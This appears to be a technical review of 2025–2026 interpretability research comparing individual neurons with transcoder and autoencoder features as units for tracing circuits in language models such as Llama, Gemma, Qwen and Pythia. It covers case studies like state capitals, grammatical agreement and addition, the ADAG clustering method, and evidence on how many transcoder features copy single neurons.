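The team traced back from the five most likely next tokens and kept the 257 neurons whose scores were each at least 0.5 percent of the total. They picked by hand 23 neurons whose descriptions looked meaningful and sorted them into six groups that matched Anthropic's categories: "capital" (6 neurons), "state" (6), "Dallas" (2), "Texas" (2), "say a capital" (4) and "say Austin" (3).

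To test the groups, the researchers multiplied each group's activations by a number between −4 and 4. Every group except "state" could change the model's top answer. Because they could choose the multiplier separately for each group, how the answer changed matters more than the fact that it changed. When they suppressed the "Texas" neurons, the model named the capitals of other states. This is good evidence that the model uses the state as an intermediate step. If it had only memorised that questions about Dallas and capitals lead to Austin, we would have no reason to expect another state's capital.

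One "say a capital" neuron, number 8079 in layer 23, had a large effect on its own. Scaling its activation by factors from 0 to 2 could switch the top answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 such questions. According to its description, the neuron responds to "is" in phrases about state capitals.

The groups are named for what their neurons seem to do in this question, which can be quite different from the neurons' general descriptions. One of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston, and the other to various places in Texas. One of the "say Austin" neurons responds to words ending in "un".

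### Small circuits and single meanings

A small circuit is compatible with superposition, since every neuron in it can be polysemantic. For example, the three Pythia neurons that jointly identify "social security" would make an excellent circuit for that phrase, because the test wouldn't include the other inputs they respond to.

Neurons in the agreement circuits vary in how close they come to having a single meaning. In its top examples, one neuron in layer 17 fired on plural nouns in several languages, which is close to a single meaning. Another, in layer 19, had negative activations on plural subjects in English but positive activations, less cleanly, on what seem to be plural forms of "can" in Spanish and Portuguese.

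A neuron can also have a precise role in one task without being easy to describe in general. The team traced all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, looked for neurons whose attribution depended on the answer's last digit, and found at least one strong match for each digit. The best match for answers ending in 1 separated them from other answers almost perfectly, but its description is about the word "and" before lists. The neuron for answers ending in 7 has a more helpful description, about years such as 2017. Searching so many neurons could produce matches by luck, but scores stayed close to chance when the team searched for neurons that track the remainder after division by 3, 7 or 9.

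*Do we need sparsity afterall?*, an exploratory forum post, reports something similar in Gemma-2-2B. Most neurons looked polysemantic, and a typical neuron was active on 10 to 25 percent of tokens. But changing 100 neurons selected by gradient shifted the logit difference between two answers by 11, compared with 0.05 for random neurons. The selected neurons had sharper peaks than average, and their patterns often made sense when compared across similar prompts. The work took about 20 hours and covers few prompts, so it is weak evidence about how common such neurons are.

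*Sparse Feature Circuits* compares interpretability more directly. Its crowdworkers rated autoencoder features as significantly more interpretable than neurons. This result may not apply to hidden neurons, because the "neurons" in that study were probably coordinates of the layers' outputs.

### Templates, dictionaries and excluded neurons

All the agreement sentences follow simple templates, so a circuit might work only for those. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) used RelP to find neurons in Pythia-1b on one template, then narrowed the circuit to 18 neurons and one attention head. This circuit also carried the main signal for agreement in other kinds of sentence, including ones from Wikipedia.

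Yao and colleagues also found that Pythia-1b learned agreement within the first 2 percent of training, when its circuit still had many neurons. The circuit then shrank, though not steadily, while accuracy hardly changed, so the model didn't need a small circuit to get agreement right. To track this, they counted the neurons needed for only half of the effect, a looser standard than near-perfect faithfulness, so their counts aren't comparable with the 200 neurons found in Llama. The Transluce team suggests that gated layers may help models keep their neurons sparse, but Pythia's neurons are ungated, so gating isn't necessary for a small agreement circuit.

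The comparison with dictionaries is limited because the Llama autoencoders were existing public ones, trained on layer outputs or the residual stream, and the benchmark included no transcoders. In Gemma-2-2B, the team tried autoencoders with 16,000 and 65,000 features and found that size made little difference. Neurons remained competitive with both, and with a 16,000-feature autoencoder in Gemma-2-9B. These results make it less likely that neurons matched dictionaries only because one set of dictionaries was poor. But the Gemma autoencoders were also public ones, so the results don't show how neurons compare with the best possible dictionary.

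Neurons tied with the dictionaries even though the benchmark favoured the dictionaries in one respect. A dictionary circuit, unlike a neuron circuit, could include a single node for the autoencoder's error, which is everything in the activations that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. *Sparse Feature Circuits* warns that these error nodes can't be fairly compared with neurons, because each one holds a whole vector.

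The team also argues that earlier work didn't test neurons fairly. Anthropic reported in 2025 that neurons did worse than transcoders in circuits, but it had selected the neurons by how active they were. In BERT, too, high activation was a poor guide to which neurons mattered. The team thinks researchers should find out how much they can explain with neurons before assuming that they need a dictionary.

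*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* removes 12 neurons by hand from its case studies. These neurons appeared in every dataset and at many token positions, so they seemed to carry no information specific to a task. But in an experiment where Llama had to guess a user's gender, seven of the 12 had average scores of about 3 to 10 percent each for one group of users, well above the 0.5 percent threshold for including a neuron. These scores can't be added up, because earlier neurons act partly through later ones. Leaving the 12 out is reasonable when the question is why the model answered Austin rather than Sacramento, but the remaining circuit doesn't explain everything the model needs to produce an answer.

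### ADAG

The team acknowledges that 257 neurons are too many for a person to interpret easily and that hand-picking 23 of them isn't a good general solution. The follow-up, *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), automates the grouping and the descriptions.

Descriptions based on top activations describe the text where a neuron fires. In Llama, the eight preceding tokens explain a neuron's activation well only in the first three layers. Arora and colleagues therefore give each neuron two profiles for every prompt. The input profile records how much each token contributed to the neuron's activation, and the output profile records how much the neuron promoted or suppressed each likely answer.

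Two neurons belong together if both profiles are similar. For each prompt, the method computes the cosine similarity $a$ of the input profiles and $b$ of the output profiles, sets negative values to zero, and combines them as

$$\frac{2ab}{a+b} .$$

If two neurons respond to the same tokens but push towards opposite answers, $a$ might be 1 and $b$ would be 0. The formula gives 0, whereas an ordinary average would give 0.5, which might put them in the same group. The method averages the result over all prompts in which both neurons appear, then uses a standard clustering algorithm to sort the neurons into a number of groups chosen by the researcher.

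ADAG then describes each group's profiles and scores the descriptions by simulation, as OpenAI did for single neurons in GPT-2. On the hand-made groups for the Dallas question, ADAG's descriptions scored 0.774 for inputs and 0.812 for outputs, compared with 0.779 and 0.648 for a human expert's. ADAG had an advantage because it kept the best of 20 attempts. Some of its descriptions are still poor. One for the "Texas Dallas" group lists "hard drinks" among its examples of places.

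The groups themselves worked better. With no hand-picking of neurons, Arora and colleagues sorted the neurons from the whole set of capital questions into 64 groups and switched them off one at a time. On the Dallas question, Llama normally gives Austin a probability of 96.5 percent:

| Group switched off | Top answer | Other notable answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | Austin, 96.5% | Texas, 1.4–1.8% in most tests of irrelevant groups |
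| "Capital city first token" | Texas, 93.4% | Oklahoma, 3.2% |
| "Dallas Texas" | Austin, 52.7% | Oklahoma, 22.1% |
| "Not southern capitals" | Austin, 98.4% | Texas, 1.2% |

Most other groups had little effect. The same two steps emerge when a program does the sorting, which partly answers the objection about hand-picking. In Qwen3 32B, a larger model, switching off a group labelled "Austin Dallas capital" reduced Austin from nearly 100 percent to 2.6 percent. Switching off another group, labelled as being about Sacramento and other capitals beginning with S, reduced it to 1.0 percent. That group's label is misleading, since the group evidently handles capitals more broadly.

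Researchers can also use ADAG to investigate behaviour that nobody has already explained. Arora and colleagues studied a prompt in which an impatient user complains of "ridiculous" advice and asks about leftover pills. Llama gave harmful advice in 28 percent of replies. Switching off a group of 13 neurons that respond to "pills" raised this to 88 percent, and doubling the activations of 23 neurons that respond to "ridiculous" raised it to 90 percent. Both changes also made more replies incoherent, but there is separate evidence that the groups matter. Across about 150 rewordings of the prompt, harmful replies were more common when the "ridiculous" group had a higher attribution score (a correlation of 0.71) and less common when the "pills" group did (−0.70).

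Addition was harder to control. For 18 + 24, the method found groups that track even answers and answers near 42, but switching off or doubling a single group never changed the model's top answer. Several groups probably support the right answer at once, so removing one isn't enough to change it. In such cases, even a well-described group doesn't explain the answer on its own, and testing the explanation would require changing several groups together.

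## Transcoder features that turn out to be neurons

The research that traced Llama's behaviour treated neurons and dictionary features as rival units for building circuits. In October 2026, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that many transcoder features nearly copy single neurons, and that in the second half of a typical model these features account for about half of a transcoder's activity. Their work began with a 2025 comparison in which neurons did badly.

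### Neurons as a stand-in for the layer

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, built replacement models, which are copies of a language model with a sparser component in place of each feedforward layer. If the copy still makes the same predictions, researchers can trace the sparse component instead of the original layer. They tried three components in an 18-layer model:

- ordinary transcoders, one per layer
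- a cross-layer transcoder, whose features read the residual stream at one layer and can write to the outputs of that layer and all later ones
- the model's own neurons, with every activation below a threshold set to zero

The largest cross-layer transcoder, with 10 million features, predicted the same next token as the original model on about half of the test prompts. Both kinds of transcoder substantially outperformed the neurons on reconstruction, sparsity and interpretability at every threshold.

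The threshold may have put neurons at a disadvantage. If the model's neurons were gated, removing everything below a positive threshold would have removed every negative activation, however strong. A single threshold may also work poorly for some layers. In Qwen 3 models, the threshold that keeps a fixed number of neurons grows about tenfold from early to late layers.

### One gated neuron as two features

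Shabalin and Piotrowski changed both parts of this procedure. Write $W_{\text{gate}}$ and $W_{\text{up}}$ for a gated neuron's two input vectors. Its activation is

$$a = \sigma(g)\,u, \qquad g = W_{\text{gate}}\cdot x, \qquad u = W_{\text{up}}\cdot x ,$$

where $\sigma$ is Swish or GELU. When $g$ is large and positive, $\sigma(g)$ is close to $g$, so the activation is close to the product $gu$. When $g$ is clearly negative, $\sigma(g)$ is close to zero. With Swish, the four combinations of sign give:

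| $g$ | $u$ | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 8.6 |
| 3 | −3 | −8.6 |
| −3 | 3 | −0.4 |
| −3 | −3 | 0.4 |

Strong activations therefore come in two kinds, both with a positive $g$. In the models they examined, the two kinds were about equally common.

Each kind has its own input direction. The two input vectors, $W_{\text{gate}}$ and $W_{\text{up}}$, are nearly perpendicular in these models. Suppose they also have the same length, and let $\theta$ be the angle between the input and $W_{\text{gate}}$ in the plane of the two vectors. For inputs of a fixed length, the product $gu$ is proportional to $\cos\theta\sin\theta$, or $\tfrac12\sin 2\theta$. The product is largest at 45 degrees, along $W_{\text{up}} + W_{\text{gate}}$, and most negative at −45 degrees, along $W_{\text{gate}} - W_{\text{up}}$.

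Shabalin and Piotrowski write the second direction with the opposite sign, as $W_{\text{up}} - W_{\text{gate}}$, because moving the input in that direction raises the activation towards zero. They treat each neuron as two features, one with input direction $W_{\text{up}} + W_{\text{gate}}$ and value vector $v$, the other with $W_{\text{up}} - W_{\text{gate}}$ and $-v$. A layer with 10,240 neurons then has 20,480 features, each with one input and one output direction, like a transcoder feature. This description holds only for strong activations, because for weak ones the neuron is not close to a simple product.

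Finally, they keep the $k$ neurons with the largest absolute activations on each token, with $k$ between 32 and 128, and set the rest to zero. The pruned layer has the form of a narrow transcoder but needs no training, and its threshold adjusts automatically to each layer.

### Better predictions from a worse reconstruction

The comparison of pruned neurons with transcoders used two measures. The fraction of variance unexplained measures how badly a component reconstructs the layer's output. It is 0 for a perfect reconstruction and 1 for a component that always gives the average output. KL divergence measures how far the replacement model's next-token probabilities are from the original model's, and is 0 when the two are identical.

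At first, they got the same result as Ameisen and colleagues. Pruning the neurons in Gemma 3 4B gave a high KL divergence and left more than 100 percent of the variance unexplained. A likely reason is that Gemma 3 normalises the feedforward output before adding it to the residual stream, so removing most of the neurons changes the scale of the rest.

The repair was to multiply the pruned output by a trained matrix. For Gemma 3 4B, this matrix has 2,560 rows and columns and about 8 percent as many weights as the layer. With this matrix, the neurons had a lower KL divergence than the transcoders, but their reconstruction was still clearly worse. The same was true of the other models. Adding a direct linear path from the layer's input to its output improved the reconstruction further but did not improve the predictions.

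Both results can hold because reconstruction error counts every direction in the output equally, while later layers may use some directions much more than others. Suppose a layer's output is $(1, 3)$ and only the first number affects the next-token prediction. A component that outputs $(1, 0)$ leaves the prediction unchanged despite a squared error of 9, while one that outputs $(0, 3)$ changes the prediction with a squared error of only 1.

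A transcoder that explains more of the variance than another can also have a higher KL divergence. One standard transcoder for layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B left 19.5 percent of the variance unexplained and had a KL divergence of 1.29. Another, whose input vectors were set to neuron directions at the start of training, left 20.9 percent unexplained but had a KL divergence of 1.16.

The neurons' advantage on KL divergence may come partly from the correction matrix, which was trained in part to reduce that measure. The paper describes no matching correction for the transcoders, and a fair test would give both the same final adjustment. Another measure, the replacement score, is the share of influence on a prediction that can be traced through a circuit to the input tokens without passing through reconstruction errors. The Gemma Scope transcoders, a public set for Google's Gemma models, scored higher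 than neurons on this measure when 10 to 100 units were active per token, but transcoders that keep a fixed number of features active did not.

### Meanings across the range

In the comparison with learned dictionaries, neurons matched transcoder features on interpretability only for their strongest activations. In each trial, the researchers gave Claude ten passages that activated one unit and ten that activated another, and asked which unit a further passage activated. They drew one passage from each of ten equal slices of a unit's activations to cover the whole range.

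In a follow-up, Shabalin and Piotrowski took up to 4,096 strong activations from each of 50 neurons and sorted each neuron's activations into 16 clusters, according to which other neurons were active at the same time. When Claude had to choose which of two clusters a passage came from, it was right 93 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The clusters are therefore distinct, but they could still be aspects of one meaning.

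The neurons' disadvantage on rare word pairs varied a lot between models and transcoders. The table gives how often the unit that best detected a pair in the first six layers also had its strongest activation in web text on that pair:

| Model | Units | Strongest activation is on the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | Neurons | 0.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | Gemma Scope transcoder | 75.6% |
| Qwen 3 4B | Neurons | 0.6% |
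| Qwen 3 4B | Ordinary transcoder | 2.6% |
| Qwen 3 4B | Transcoder whose smaller subsets must also work alone | 21.7% |
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | Neurons in the routed experts | 20.1% |

The transcoders' advantage depends on how they were trained, since the ordinary Qwen transcoder hardly beats the neurons. Without any dictionary, Gemma 4, a mixture of experts, did nearly as well as the better Qwen transcoder. It has 90,112 neurons in the routed experts of each layer, compared with 10,240 in a layer of Gemma 3 4B, so each pair has many more candidate neurons.

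### What counts as a neuron feature

When Shabalin and Piotrowski traced the same prompts with transcoders and with neurons, they often found a transcoder feature in one circuit and a neuron in the other that responded to similar text, promoted similar tokens and had similar connections. They call such a transcoder feature a neuron feature. In practice, they require both its input and output vectors to have a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 with those of the same neuron, split by sign.

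Both thresholds are far above chance. In a space of 2,560 dimensions, the closest of 20,480 random directions would typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.08 with a given feature. In most of the transcoders, the neuron features also form a separate cluster on a plot of the two similarities.

Similar weights don't guarantee similar behaviour, so the researchers also compared activations. They sampled features whose output vectors closely matched a neuron's (a cosine of at least 0.8) but whose input vectors ranged from a poor match to a perfect one. They then checked how well the neuron's activation predicted whether the feature was active, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction:

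| Cosine of input vectors | Median score |
|---|---|
| 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.61 |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.66 |
| 0.7 to 0.85 | 0.98 |
| 0.85 to 1 | 1.00 |

A match in output vectors is therefore not enough to show that a feature closely follows a neuron. The sharp change near 0.7 also suggests that the looser threshold of 0.6 includes some features that don't.

A neuron feature doesn't copy its neuron exactly, even when the two match well. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, a neuron feature typically fires about a third as often as its neuron ranks among the 32 most active neurons, so it covers only some of the neuron's contexts. A neuron feature could therefore have a single meaning even if its neuron has several.

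### How common they are

The 13 public transcoders in the study cover Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. The Gemma 3 family allows the cleanest comparison by size, because each layer's transcoder has 262,144 features whatever the model. In this table, the columns for two-thirds depth use a threshold of 0.6, and the columns for each half of the model use 0.7 and average over layers:

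| Model | Share of dictionary, two-thirds depth | Share of activations, two-thirds depth | Share of activations, first half | Share of activations, second half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 5.9% | 57.9% | 27% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 8.9% | 63.8% | 22% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15.6% | 73.7% | 12% | 43% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.1% | 82.8% | 22% | 55% |

Neuron features account for most activations at two-thirds depth, even though they are a minority of the dictionary, because they fire on average more than ten times as often as other features. Across all 13 transcoders, their share of activations in the second half of the model ranged from 14 to 59 percent, with a median of 51. In two of the 13, their share was higher in the first half.

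Neuron features make up a steadily larger share of the dictionary as model size increases. Shabalin and Piotrowski attribute this to the number of neurons, which grows while the dictionary stays the same size. That can only be part of the explanation, because the 27B model has about three times as many neurons per layer as the 1B model but six times the share of neuron features. The 27B model has over two neuron features for each signed neuron, compared with about one in the 1B model. The share of activations from neuron features rises with model size only in the columns for two-thirds depth, so that trend is less certain.

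Neuron features are also common in circuits. In the last third of the layers, they made up at least 40 percent of the nodes for eight of nine transcoders and about 38 percent for the ninth. In the first third, they made up at most 33 percent. This fits the evidence from Pythia that early layers spread word pairs over many polysemantic neurons.

### Whether the other features describe the layer

The boldest claim in the paper is that only neuron features have a stable correspondence with something in the underlying layer. One test of this is to train two transcoders that differ only in their random starting weights. A feature recurs if the other transcoder has one with similar input and output vectors (cosines above 0.7). These are the results for layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, using transcoders that keep the 64 most active features:

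| Features in dictionary | Recurring features | Of these, neuron features |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 78% |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 62% |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 48% |

About 90 percent of neuron features recur across random starts, compared with about 9 percent of other features in the smallest dictionary and 1 percent in the largest. Making the dictionary 30 times larger only about doubled the number of recurring features, so most of the extra features depend on the random start.

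JumpReLU transcoders, which use a learned threshold for each feature instead of keeping a fixed number of features active, gave a very different result. With 262,000 features, about 67,000 recurred, but only 13,000 were neuron features, so at least 54,000 recurred without copying a neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski acknowledge these features but don't explain them. These features matter because the Gemma Scope transcoders, which supply much of their other evidence, also use JumpReLU.

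A second test compares the transcoder's Jacobian with the real layer's. A layer's Jacobian at a given token is the matrix of slopes that describes how its output changes when its input changes slightly. Each active transcoder feature contributes the outer product of its output and input vectors, and these contributions add up to the transcoder's Jacobian. In layer 22, the two Jacobians had a cosine similarity of about 0.3. Neuron features alone also reached about 0.3, while the remaining features reached only about 0.05.

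This is good evidence that neuron features account for nearly all of the transcoder's match to the layer's Jacobian. But the match is weak overall, because a cosine of 0.3 means that even the best rescaling of the transcoder's Jacobian accounts for only 9 percent of the squared norm of the layer's.

The test also penalises features that combine several neurons. Suppose $m$ neurons always fire together, and their keys are at right angles to one another, as are their value vectors. Copies of all $m$ neurons would match the Jacobian perfectly, but a single feature that sums their keys and sums their value vectors would have a cosine of only $1/\sqrt m$, or 0.19 for 27 neurons. Such a feature correctly describes the effect of the whole group firing, but not the effect of moving the input towards one neuron's key. The Arabic feature from 2023, which draws on at least 27 neurons, might fail the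 test for the same reason.

The last test measures how far training moved each feature from its random starting direction. In a transcoder that keeps 64 features per token, neuron features ended up unrelated to their starting directions. The other features had a median cosine of 0.48 with theirs, compared with about 0 for unrelated directions, so their directions are partly left over from the random start. Korznikov and colleagues found a related problem in autoencoders, which scored almost as well when their features had to stay near random directions. In the JumpReLU transcoder, however, most active features moved far from their starting directions, whether or not they matched a neuron.

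The tests of recurrence and starting directions support the claim mainly for transcoders that keep a fixed number of features, while the breakdown of Jacobians covers only JumpReLU transcoders, so neither type has strong support from all the tests. The evidence that neuron features track the layer is much stronger than the evidence that no other features do.

A case study of addition also supports this. Earlier work had traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in layer 18. In a public transcoder for that layer, Shabalin and Piotrowski found 87 features that write to the same part of the output, 63 of them with output vectors close to a neuron's. Removing all 87 lowered accuracy from 94.3 to 30.6 percent. Removing only the 63 lowered it to 75.2 percent, and removing only the other 24 had no noticeable effect. They regard the 24 as artefacts of training, but these features seem able to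 support the right answer when the 63 are missing, since removing them as well lowered accuracy from 75.2 to 30.6 percent.

### Two-thirds unmatched and half the activity

Ye and colleagues found no close neuron for 66 percent of transcoder features in Gemma-2-2B, which seems to conflict with these results. Most of the conflict comes from what the two teams counted:

| | Ye and colleagues | Shabalin and Piotrowski |
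|---|---|---|
| Layers | Layer 13 of 26 | All layers, with the highest shares mostly in the second half |
| Vectors compared | Output only | Input and output |
| Thresholds | Unmatched below 0.3, matched above 0.9 | Neuron feature above 0.6 or 0.7 |
| Main count | Entries in the dictionary | Activations |

Most features in the newer study's dictionary are not neuron features either. At two-thirds depth in Gemma 3 4B, 9 percent of the features are neuron features, but they produce 64 percent of the activations. The older study also left 31 percent of features between its two thresholds, and some of these would count as neuron features with a threshold of 0.6 or 0.7.

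The sign of the neurons probably matters too. Ye and colleagues' formula selects the neuron whose value vector has the highest cosine similarity with the feature's. A feature that copies the negative side of a gated neuron would have a cosine near −1 with that neuron, so the formula would miss it.

Some of the difference between the two studies may be real. In the older study, 5.7 percent of neurons had a transcoder feature with a cosine above 0.9. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the figure was 56 percent with 32,000 features and 86 percent with 256,000, again comparing only output vectors. The second study counted cosines of both signs and used a later layer of a different model and larger dictionaries. Nobody has measured how much each difference contributed.

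Training can approximate a layer's output without recovering its neurons, so a missing match does not show that the transcoder invented a feature. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained a new gated layer to imitate an existing one of the same width. The new layer could have copied every neuron, but only 73 percent of the original neurons had a match at a threshold of 0.7. When the new layer was a quarter as wide, only 6 percent had a match, although it still reproduced most of the output.

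### What transcoders still add

Transcoders reconstruct the layer's output better, and some of their features detect rare word pairs that no single neuron represents cleanly. They may help most in early layers, where fewer features copy neurons. They can also sometimes combine neurons into a cleaner unit. When Gemma 3 4B is asked to translate the Russian word for "red", three relevant neurons activate in layer 22. One responds to "red" and "transparent", another to colours in general, and the third to similar-sounding words such as "ted", "teddy" and "red".

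One transcoder has a feature whose strongest activations are all on "red". Its output vector is roughly 0.68 times one neuron's plus 0.38 times a second's, with small contributions from two others. This combination has a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the feature's output vector, compared with 0.73 for the first neuron alone. The three Pythia neurons for "social security" combine in a similar way. Shabalin and Piotrowski are not sure that the model uses such a combination as a unit.

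They advise against using transcoders with fewer than four times as many features as the layer has neurons. They conclude that this practically rules out transcoders for mixtures of experts. One layer of Qwen 3.5 35B A3B has 131,584 neurons, so even a transcoder with 262,144 features has only about two per neuron, or one for each sign. When they trained one, it recovered about a quarter of the neurons.

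These conclusions also change how to read earlier comparisons between dictionaries. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose found in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) that transcoder features were significantly more interpretable than autoencoder features. If many of the most active transcoder features are near-copies of neurons, the neurons might account for part of that advantage, though neither paper tests this.

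### Other work on neurons in late 2026

Several researchers made a broader case for neurons at about the same time. In October, Cammarata's informal essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* proposed, as a working hypothesis, that the field had misread its classic examples of polysemantic neurons, and that architectural problems and weak tools explained much of the apparent disorder. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) presents gated neurons as sparse, predictable and possible to describe concisely. Neither argument settles whether the remaining transcoder features are real.

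Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, look at what a neuron adds to the residual stream instead of everything that activates it. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes "John" both when the answer is John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is the Gospel writer, although the inputs have little in common. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less.

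That makes a neuron easier to interpret on a given prompt, but it doesn't show that the neuron has only one meaning. The toy models predict that most features sharing a neuron seldom occur together, so superposition would also produce a low rate of simultaneous meanings. The companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, reports that selected neurons steer a model about as well as trained methods. These neurons detect harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.
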